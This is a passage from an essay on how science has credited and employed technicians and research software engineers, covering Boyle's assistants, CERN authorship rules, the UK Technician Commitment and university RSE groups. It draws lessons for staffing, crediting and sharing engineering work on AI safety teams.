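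Shapin's explanation is mainly about status. People trusted a gentleman's word more than a servant's because the gentleman had his own income and no need to please anyone, while the servant depended on his master for a living. Educated people also thought that knowledge came from reasoning about an experiment rather than from the manual work of doing it, and that a master could take credit for what his servants did. Assistants were most likely to appear in the text when something went wrong, such as a leak or a broken glass.

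If Shapin is right, becoming more skilful wouldn't have helped most of these assistants, because Boyle already relied on their skill. But most of the evidence comes from what Boyle and other gentlemen wrote, so we know very little about what the assistants thought of the arrangement.

### Technicians in two biology laboratories

Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky studied technicians in two biology laboratories for *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994). They used participant observation, in which researchers spend long periods alongside the people they study. One laboratory produced monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a protein that sticks to one particular target. The other ran flow cytometers, machines that measure cells one at a time.

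According to Barley and Bechky, technicians work at an "empirical interface" between physical things and the symbols that scientists use to reason about them. In flow cytometry, for example, a technician stains cells with a fluorescent dye and sends them in single file through a laser beam. Detectors turn the flashes of light into numbers, and a computer plots each cell as a dot. The technician then decides which dots are living cells of the right kind and which are debris. The scientist gets a percentage that can go straight into a table. The machine will still produce a percentage if the laser is badly aligned or half of the cells are dying.

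Technicians therefore had to look after the cells and the machine as well as take the measurements. In *Craft Knowledge and the Advancement of Science*, Bovenberg (2023) summarises the requirements as some formal biology plus practical knowledge of particular materials and machines, such as how to align the cytometer or tell "happy" cells from "unhappy" ones. The technicians had skills that few of the scientists had, and the scientists' conclusions depended on those skills.

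Evidence from two laboratories can't show how common this is, and equipment has changed a lot since 1994. But *The Cycle of Doubt* (Woo and Walsh, 2025) still describes preparing samples, making chemicals and operating instruments as work that can fail in many unexpected ways.

### Staff who look after shared machines

The technicians in older studies usually worked for one group of scientists. For a dissertation, Bovenberg spent several years studying staff who serve many groups, at four university facilities where researchers make microscopic devices. Barley co-chaired the dissertation committee, so the study isn't a fully independent check on the earlier work, but its setting is closer to that of a platform team at an AI laboratory.

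Each major machine had a "tool owner", who maintained and repaired it for years and adjusted it for each project. Staff also helped with what they called process integration, making sure that one step in building a device didn't spoil another. For example, adding a layer that needs a very hot furnace could ruin metal already on the device, and someone who knew only the furnace might not foresee this. Experienced staff mentally broke an unfamiliar device into simple structures they had seen in other projects, often from unrelated fields.

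Visiting researchers struggled to reuse a solution from one project in the next, but tool owners could often work out why it had succeeded and so apply it to a wider class of problems. Tool owners were also better placed to pass it on, because researchers used the facility for limited periods, knew little about other people's projects and often worried that a rival would publish first. Bovenberg therefore argues that funders are wrong to expect shared facilities to spread knowledge mainly through chance meetings between scientists, since the staff spread more of it.

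Papers often leave out what support staff contributed, but scientists sometimes acknowledge it later. Brian Kobilka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had trouble growing protein crystals large and robust enough to study with X-rays. Staff at Argonne National Laboratory modified their equipment to produce very narrow beams that could probe the delicate crystals with little radiation. "We couldn't have determined the structure of the receptor without this collaboration," Kobilka recalled. In this case, the Argonne staff were also co-authors of the paper.

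### Authorship at CERN

Particle physicists don't leave such decisions to each paper's lead scientist. ATLAS and CMS are the two largest general-purpose experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each uses a huge detector to record proton collisions, and each detector took thousands of people many years to build. Someone who spent a decade working on the detector may have no part in analysing a particular set of collisions, but the analysis depends on that work.

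According to Wissenschaftliche Integrität, a German website on research integrity, experiments of this kind normally list all their members as authors, whether they wrote the text, analysed the data, ran the experiment or built and calibrated the detector. The names are usually in strict alphabetical order, so their position doesn't show what each person did. Each collaboration sets its own rules for who qualifies and how long new members must wait.

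To become an author at ATLAS, a newcomer has typically had to spend about a year in the collaboration and complete a technical qualification task of around 80 working days, such as calibrating part of the detector or improving the software that decides which collisions to record. Analysing data to make a discovery doesn't count. The newcomer then signs every general ATLAS paper, including those on subjects they have never worked on. Member institutes also share the service work of taking control room shifts, checking data and maintaining software, according to how many authors each has. CMS has a similar system.

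If each of ATLAS's roughly 3,000 authors had done an 80-day task, the total would be 240,000 days, or nearly 1,100 years of full-time work. The task also requires physicists who care only about analysis to learn something about how the detector produces their data, a requirement with no equivalent in safety teams that keep the engineer and scientist roles apart.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can learn almost nothing about who did what from an author list. In 2015, ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages. Many ATLAS papers appear in reference lists as "Georges Aad et al." because Aad's name comes first alphabetically. The University of Geneva's *List of representative ATLAS-related journal publications* lists the papers to which its team contributed directly, since a full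 list of the papers they signed wouldn't show this. One of the "Aad et al." entries is a 2023 instrumentation paper with an ordinary author list, which makes it easier to see who built what.

Within ATLAS, people still keep track of who contributed what, and as at Bell Labs, outsiders don't see the ranking. Internal notes name those who carried out an analysis, and conference talks also serve as a reward. In feedback on good practice, ATLAS (2020) described merging a list of selected speakers with a list of volunteers and ranking everyone by their contributions. It called alphabetical author lists a great strength, but admitted that it had to be more open about how it appoints group leaders. ATLAS had already set up a task force on recognition in 2013–14 and done a follow-up study in 2018, so equal billing on papers evidently hadn't settled how to recognize individual work.

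The system also leaves out some of the people who build things. ATLAS has about 6,000 members, roughly twice its number of authors. Some of the rest are students who haven't qualified yet, but many are engineers, technicians and support staff. Particle physics has been very good at crediting physicists who build instruments, but it has done less for people whose whole career is technical.

### The UK Technician Commitment

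British universities have tried to improve technicians' standing more directly. Before the Technician Commitment began, the Gatsby Foundation's *Technicians in Universities* noted that researchers had hardly studied technicians' skills and training. It also noted that universities were reporting a shortage of technicians that hampered research. Thirty-six universities and research institutes signed the Commitment when it began in May 2017. According to the Gatsby Foundation's *Technician Commitment*, about half of the country's universities and research institutes had signed within a year.

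Signatories of the Technician Commitment promise to work on visibility, recognition, career development and the sustainability of technical skills. Imperial College London describes visibility as making technicians identifiable and their contribution visible inside and outside the institution. Recognition includes support for professional registration. Sustainability mostly means training new technicians, since many experienced ones are retiring. An institution's leaders must sign the pledge and appoint someone to run it. A year later, the institution assesses itself and submits a two-year action plan for review by people from other institutions, followed by a three-year plan. The pledge does not require institutions to pay technicians more or promote them.

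The best public evidence on the Technician Commitment's results is a 2021 evaluation by York Consulting, which the Commitment paid for. The consultants examined 30 self-assessments, surveyed technicians and the people running the scheme, and wrote four case studies. The Commitment's *Progress and Impact* (2021) summarises what technicians said.

| Technicians who agreed that, because of the Commitment | Share |
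|---|---|
| Technicians were more visible inside their institution | More than 1 in 3 |
| Technicians were more recognised | 1 in 3 |
| Career development had improved | 1 in 5 |
| The sustainability of technical skills had improved | 1 in 5 |

Technicians' careers understandably improved more slowly than their visibility. A university can put its technicians on a website in a week, but creating a senior technical post takes money and a permanent change to the pay structure. Several signatories set up career pathways, and some changed their authorship policies to recognise technicians' contributions. But technicians still saw a "career ceiling", and the people running the scheme were more positive than the technicians about all of its aims. That difference makes the institutions' own progress reports hard to rely on.

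These are also opinions rather than measurements of careers. The summary doesn't compare promotions or pay before and after 2017, or between universities that signed and those that didn't. Some institutions had only recently joined, and the pandemic had disrupted others, so it may have been too early to expect much change.

Later sources don't settle the question. Vere (2022), in *The Technician Commitment*, studied seven institutions and found "some positive change for the technical community". Vere began as a junior technician and led the creation of the scheme, so the study draws on unusual inside knowledge but is far from neutral. The interviewees were the people leading the scheme at each institution, the group that tended to see more progress in 2021. The Technician Commitment (2026) reports that by its ninth anniversary it had more than 150 member organisations, which had identified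 over 3,500 actions to support technical staff, and that 70 institutions had won awards for progress. These figures show a lot of activity but not how many technicians got a better job.

### How well does the comparison hold for AI safety?

Research engineers have much in common with these technicians. Both build equipment that nobody can buy, and defending the science requires someone who knows that equipment. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked Boyle's experiments by attacking the pump, which leaked. A critic of a safety paper might similarly ask whether a result came from a cache or a limit on reply length.

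Scientists still depend on skills that are hard to write down, although software changes this a good deal. In an earlier book with Simon Schaffer, Shapin found that nobody had managed to build a working air pump from Boyle's description alone, and that the successful builders had all seen one. Apollo Research, by contrast, could download the AI Security Institute's testing software. A scientist can also read an engineer's code line by line, which is impossible with a technician's sense that some cells look unhealthy. But the download doesn't include the judgement needed to recognise a suspicious training run, or to guess which part of a large system is causing it. Barley and Bechky's account of technicians applies best to that kind of knowledge.

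The comparison with research engineers is much weaker on pay. Boyle's assistants were servants, and university technicians have often had little bargaining power. Pennisi's *Trade Unions Target Laboratories As Technicians Seek Better Work Life* describes how Kristine Rondeau went from doing experiments at Harvard Medical School to leading a union for clerical and technical workers, when laboratory staff were finding that they needed a union campaign to get their bosses' attention. At OpenAI, research engineers earn almost as much as research scientists. They can still miss out on credit, but OpenAI clearly doesn't regard their work as cheap labour.

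Research engineers can also leave their jobs more easily than laboratory staff can. The Scientist's *Abandoned by the System*, an opinion piece about Canadian universities, describes experienced laboratory staff who face an uncertain job market when a grant ends or the professor they work for retires. A good programmer has many more possible employers. An engineer who has spent years on one company's internal tools may be an exception, since some of that knowledge is useless elsewhere.

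Boyle's reason for distrusting servants is also mostly no longer a reason to treat engineers differently from scientists. By his standard, nobody on an AI company's payroll would be an independent witness.

CERN's rules would be difficult to copy because they suit thousands of people who share one instrument for decades. A safety team may replace its tools within a year, and a fellow on a three-month placement would leave before finishing an 80-day qualification task. A team of ten also doesn't need an alphabetical author list that leaves out who did what, because it could describe each person's part in a paragraph.

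AI safety may differ most from other sciences in how easily one person can do both jobs. No physicist can build ATLAS alone, and a biologist who wants to run a flow cytometer well needs regular practice on an expensive machine. A safety researcher can learn to run a prompting study on a laptop, and can now get an AI agent to write much of the code. But the history of science suggests that the roles can stay separate even when one person has the skills for both. Hooke built Boyle's pump, then ran experiments for the Royal Society and in 1665 published *Micrographia*, a celebrated book of his microscope discoveries. He could already do both jobs as Boyle's assistant, but he needed a position that let him publish under his own name.

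## What can safety teams take from research software engineering?

In 2012, people who wrote software for university scientists had no agreed job title, let alone a position like the one that let Hooke publish under his own name. Eight of them discussed this at an Oxford workshop run by the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that helps researchers improve their software. According to the institute, they realised that programmers lacked even a name, which was more basic than recognition. James Hetherington, one of the eight, recalls in the Society of Research Software Engineering's *UCL* (2018) that people arrived talking about "scientific programmers" and left talking about "research software engineers".

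A research software engineer writes and maintains software for research at a university or institute. Universities had already tried hiring contract programmers, but good programmers with no research experience usually struggled, and those who understood research had no career path that gave them a reason to stay.

Research software engineers organised quickly once their occupation had a name. According to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Engineers*, 56 people came to their first workshop in 2013. The British association had 1,272 members by August 2018, according to Katz, McHenry and colleagues' *Research Software Development & Management in Universities* (2019). It became a charity in 2019 and began to charge for membership. The Society of Research Software Engineering's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2026) gives 755 paid members in June 2026, and 7,848 people in its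 online chat, just over 1,000 of them active. The American association passed 4,000 registered members in April 2026, according to Tapera's *US-RSE May 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

The name "research software engineer" hasn't standardized job titles. Tapera cites a count of more than 190 titles among roughly 400 people who worked on research software. AI laboratories have the opposite problem of giving one title to people who do very different jobs.

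### Contracts, promotion and recognition

More than 950 people from 55 countries answered the newest international survey of the profession, in 2026. Donnay announced the results in *RSE Survey Data Release* (2026), with the full dataset available to download or explore on an online dashboard. The organisers planned to publish detailed analyses over the following year.

Older survey results give a rough idea of research software engineers' contracts. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Current employment* reports that 20 of the 32 Australian respondents in 2022 had fixed-term contracts. The other 12 had permanent posts, three of which still depended on project money. The permanent share had fallen from 48% in 2018 to 37.5%, but it would not have fallen if four of the respondents on fixed-term contracts had been permanent instead.

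The best-documented case on promotion is Princeton University, which had only two grades for research software engineers by 2020 and kept losing people to industry. In November 2022 it introduced six grades and let engineers reach the top one without managing anybody. *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim, 2026) reports that turnover fell from 70% over the five years before the change to 7% over the three years after it, which is a drop from about 14% to about 2% a year. That is a big improvement, but the new grades came with salary ranges based on market rates, and many of the engineers had joined too recently to be likely to leave. Some couldn't move up because the grant that paid for them had no money for a more senior post.

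The Netherlands eScience Center, a national institute, surveyed its own engineers for *What is exactly a Research Software Engineer?* (2026). Of the 28 who answered, 15 saw themselves more as engineers and eight more as researchers. Of the 21 who mostly did engineering, eight wanted more research and seven wanted more engineering. Managers therefore can't assume that every engineer wants to be a scientist. About a third didn't consider academic publications an important part of their work, but nearly all thought their employer did. Fifteen expected their next job to be of the same kind, although the survey couldn't include people who had already left.

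### Three ways to pay for an engineer

Universities and governments have tried several ways of paying for these engineers, and each has a different effect on what happens to the software.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Continuity | Maintenance | Closeness to the science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central group | Each project, by the hour, by the day or from its grant | Good if new projects keep arriving | Easiest when later projects reuse the code | Weak on short projects |
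| Engineer embedded in one laboratory | The laboratory, often with the university | Good until the engineer leaves | Good while the post lasts | Strong after a year or two |
| National centre | Public research funders | Staff outlast individual projects | Often passes to the researchers' institute | Strong during the project |

Hetherington set up a central group at University College London in 2012 and ran it like a startup, doing some free projects to win people's trust before starting to charge. Demand was high, partly because a laboratory can't hire a good postdoctoral researcher for only three or six months. Laboratories also had unspent money when someone left a project early.

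The three central groups that Katz and colleagues describe differ mostly in who loses money when work runs out. At Manchester, projects pay a day rate or a full economic cost, but the university's IT department guarantees salaries, so the group can offer permanent contracts. The Notre Dame group bills researchers by the hour and has no guaranteed funding, so it avoids hiring unless it is sure of 6 to 8 months of money. Its hourly rate also makes an engineer look expensive next to a student. The University of Illinois group is funded by many overlapping grants and uses large projects to support staff who also work on small ones. It builds general software that several projects can share, which gives it a reason to maintain the code after any one grant ends.

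Central groups can also move people between projects. Manchester once replaced a mobile developer with a web developer at short notice because a project had changed direction. But it has found that engineers need to spend at least about a day a week on a project to be much use.

*An RSE Group Model* (Cosden, 2022) describes how Princeton embeds its research software engineers in departments and laboratories. The department or laboratory typically pays up to half of an engineer's cost for one to three years, and the university pays the rest and keeps the engineer on permanently. For other posts, the laboratory pays the full cost, and the job may end when the funding does. Either way, the engineer spends about 85% of their time on the laboratory's priorities and the rest on training and work with Princeton's other engineers, such as reviewing one another's code. Cosden has seen engineers contribute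 much more after a year or two with the same scientists. By then they are also very hard to replace, and a project can stop if one leaves.

Researchers at Dutch institutions compete for engineers' time from the eScience Center, instead of money. According to its *Calls for proposals*, the centre employs around 60 engineers, although its survey went to only 38. Maastricht University describes a 2024 call in which a project could win up to about 2.3 person-years, which the centre valued at €224,000. The researchers can't spend this on something else halfway through, and they don't have to recruit anybody.

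But the centre's help normally ends with the project. In a presentation, the Netherlands eScience Center (2022) listed a condition that the researchers' own institute promise to maintain the software afterwards. This is sensible, though an institute with no engineers may struggle to keep that promise. Research Connect's *Open and Sustainable Research Software 2026 (OSS 2026)* describes a separate call in 2026 that offered engineers' time to improve existing software, so the funders apparently thought that promises weren't enough.

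### Do these groups improve research?

University research software engineering groups are probably useful, but nobody seems to have measured this well. Most of the evidence comes from people who run the groups. Hetherington says UCL's work was in "extremely high demand", and Princeton's group has grown from one engineer and a manager in 2016 to 36 engineers in 23 academic units. Universities presumably wouldn't keep expanding something useless. Still, a laboratory that can get an engineer at half price has a good reason to ask for one even if the benefit is modest.

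Research depends on software, and software errors can have serious consequences. Katz and colleagues cite a count in which 32 of 40 papers in *Nature* mentioned software, and Cosden cites a case where a software problem led to five retractions. Neither example shows whether a laboratory makes fewer such errors after a research software engineer joins, which is what a safety team would most want to know.

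In February 2025, Seip's *Call for Evidence* was still asking researchers for examples of work that had benefited from research software engineers. Such examples can show how an engineer helps, but not how often, because nobody sends in the projects where the engineer made no difference. Hetherington's advice on persuading a university is also about finding the right story. In his experience, managers don't care about better jobs for programmers, but they do care about grants paying for code that people throw away.

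Some indirect evidence supports permanent posts. Weinold, Gsell and Germann (2025) surveyed 56 people at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and found that permanent staff consistently had more software experience than others. This fits the idea that knowledge builds up where people can stay, although permanent staff are probably also older.

The eScience Center could produce much better evidence from records it must already have. Its calls are competitive, so some applicants narrowly win an engineer and others narrowly miss out. If the two groups started out about equally good, comparing their software and papers five years later would show roughly what the engineers added.

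### If AI writes the code

Research software engineers have had to explain what they are for now that AI can write code. One answer, in the eScience Center blog post *Research Software Engineers and generative AI* (ole, 2026), starts from the claim that code has no value by itself and is even "a liability", since somebody has to maintain and understand it. Engineers provide scientists with functionality, meaning what the code lets them do. Much of the job is also discussion, planning and mediation, which produce no code.

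The essay treats generative AI as one more tool to learn, and says what matters is whether the engineer is in charge of it. It borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's term "centaur", a人 human head on a horse's legs, for an engineer who asks a model to search a large code base for slow sections and misleading comments. An engineer who has to deliver three dashboards and two papers a day is a "reverse centaur", who supervises more output than anyone could check and takes the blame when it's wrong.

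How much checking someone can do depends on what they know. A beginner can safely use AI for a task whose result is easy to verify, such as sorting a list, but may not notice when a project has become harder to verify. Someone who can read the code should almost always check it in detail, and if that takes longer than writing it themselves, AI may be the wrong tool. For experts, ole recommends giving AI the tests and perhaps the documentation, but probably not the system design.

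This advice comes from one engineer who had spent some weeks trying out coding assistants, and it is more persuasive about functionality than about experts. According to ole, AI's mistakes won't fool experts. But in the same essay ole warns about people who produce more than they can review, and experts can do that too. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 80% of errors and still let one through every month once AI had made the team five times as productive.

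The essay also expresses little concern about employment, because there are far too few of these engineers for the number of researchers. The number of jobs on offer may be a better guide to job security than the need for engineers. The British Society of Research Software Engineering listed 168 job adverts on its website in 2021–22, 123 in 2023–24 and 62 in 2025–26. Employers may be advertising elsewhere, and most of the fall came before the strongest coding agents, so I wouldn't blame AI for it. But a shortage won't protect jobs if employers don't have the money to hire. *Research Software Engineers in the Age of GenAI* (2026), which has "Same Value, Changing Practice" in its title, makes much the same case as the essay and also comes from within the profession.

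### Shared tools in AI safety

If code is a liability, a field should have only as much as it needs, and the obvious way to achieve that is for many teams to share the same tools. But AI makes it easier for each team to build its own. An agent can now write a small testing framework in a day, so ten safety groups could easily end up with ten frameworks. Somebody would have to keep each one working with new models, each would have its own mistakes, and the groups' results would be harder to compare.

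Inspect, the testing framework that Apollo Research adopted and METR built on, is the best example of a shared tool in AI safety. Engineers on the AI Security Institute's Core Technology Team maintain it at British taxpayers' expense, and anyone can use it for free. This is close to the national centre model, except that the eScience Center gives away engineers' time instead of software. The big advantage is that the institute needs Inspect for its own work, so it would have to maintain it even if nobody else used it. The disadvantage is that the institute's needs will normally come first. If a new government cut the institute's budget, several organisations that have never paid for Inspect would have to find the money or the engineers to keep it going.

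The open-source library for circuit tracing has less secure support. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as paid participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so its users also got it free. But a fellowship lasts only months, and the library needs work whenever an interesting new model comes out, so its position is much like that of a project whose embedded engineer was only there temporarily.

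The two tools also credit their builders differently. Anthropic's announcement named Hanna and Piotrowski. Inspect's documentation suggests a citation that lists the institute as the author, so a paper that cites Inspect correctly still doesn't name any of the engineers. Their names are in the public record of changes to the code, where a future employer could find them, but few readers of a safety paper will look there. For a related problem, Princeton recommends that an engineer be a co-author of any paper that would not have been possible without them. Applying that rule to Inspect would make the same engineers co-authors of a large share of all papers about testing AI models, which would be excessive. Listing the main developers by name in the citation would be more reasonable and take little effort.

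Sharing a framework can also spread the same error to several organisations. Suppose an update to Inspect lowered the default limit on the length of a model's reply. Lee's study of sycophancy showed that such a limit can reverse a result. Three organisations might then run the same test, get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. With separate frameworks, their results would probably have differed, and somebody would have investigated. A popular tool has more people reading its code and reporting problems, so its bugs may not last as long. I think the case for sharing is strong, but two groups that want to check each other's most important results should run at least part of the test on different software.

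### Would a pooled engineering group work?

Small non-profits and academic laboratories could share engineers as well as software. In the earlier invented example, an engineer who saves each colleague a tenth of their time is worth having only on a team of more than 11. A group of five could not justify that engineer on its own, but five such groups have 25 researchers between them, so one shared engineer could save the equivalent of 2.5 researchers' time.

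This calculation depends on the groups needing similar tools. If one group studies activations, another tests commercial models and a third trains small networks, the engineer's tools might save each researcher only 3% of their time. Across all 25 researchers, that adds up to the work of 0.75 of a person, which is less than the engineer's own work.

Charging by the hour would probably make this worse. If an engineer costs $240,000 a year with overheads and the groups pay for 1,200 hours, the rate has to be $200 an hour. If they pay for only 800 because one of them lost a grant, the rate has to rise to $300, which gives the remaining groups a reason to buy less. Manchester avoids this by having somebody else guarantee the salaries. A safety pool would need a funder to guarantee them for long enough that good engineers would take the job.

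Even then, keeping engineers would be difficult. Princeton lost some to industry, and people who can run machine learning experiments on many chips have better job offers than most. A pool could still attract people who care about safety and don't want to work for an AI company, or who would enjoy the variety.

Timing is another problem. Exploratory projects go back and forth between results and code every few days, and an engineer who comes one day a week can't keep up. Most of these groups also submit to the same few conferences, so they would all want help in the same fortnight. Princeton usually assigns an engineer to projects in cycles of six to nine months, which is longer than many safety fellowships last.

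Some safety work isn't suitable for outsiders. An organisation that tests an unreleased model has usually promised the developer confidentiality, so it might not be able to use an engineer who works for a different group the next day.

Academic laboratories may already have an alternative to a pool. An alignment researcher at Princeton can apply to the university's research software engineering group like any other scientist, by sending a one-page letter and then a proposal of up to three pages. But a general group may not have anybody who has trained a large model or who would recognise a problem with a training run. Contract programmers had the same problem to a greater degree. Independent non-profits usually have no university group to apply to, so they would gain more from a pool.

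AI agents have also removed some of the need for a shared engineering group. A researcher who needed three weeks of an engineer's time to build a test in 2022 can now often get a usable version from an agent. A group of five still lacks someone outside the project who can tell whether the test measures what it should, and someone to maintain shared tools after the people who built them leave. Both jobs are easier to pool than day-to-day building. A review takes days rather than months, doesn't require the reviewer to be there every day, and may be better if the reviewer has no stake in the result. It would also fit ole's idea of the job, because the researcher would be paying for software that does what it should rather than for more software.

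I expect a pool like that would be useful and one that sells programming by the hour would struggle. I have little evidence for either guess, because the university groups were never set up as experiments. A funder could get better evidence quite cheaply by paying two or three engineers for a couple of years and offering their time free, as Hetherington did at first. If more groups applied than the engineers could help, the funder could choose among the good applications by lottery, then have someone who didn't know which groups had won look for errors in the results of all the groups in the lottery.
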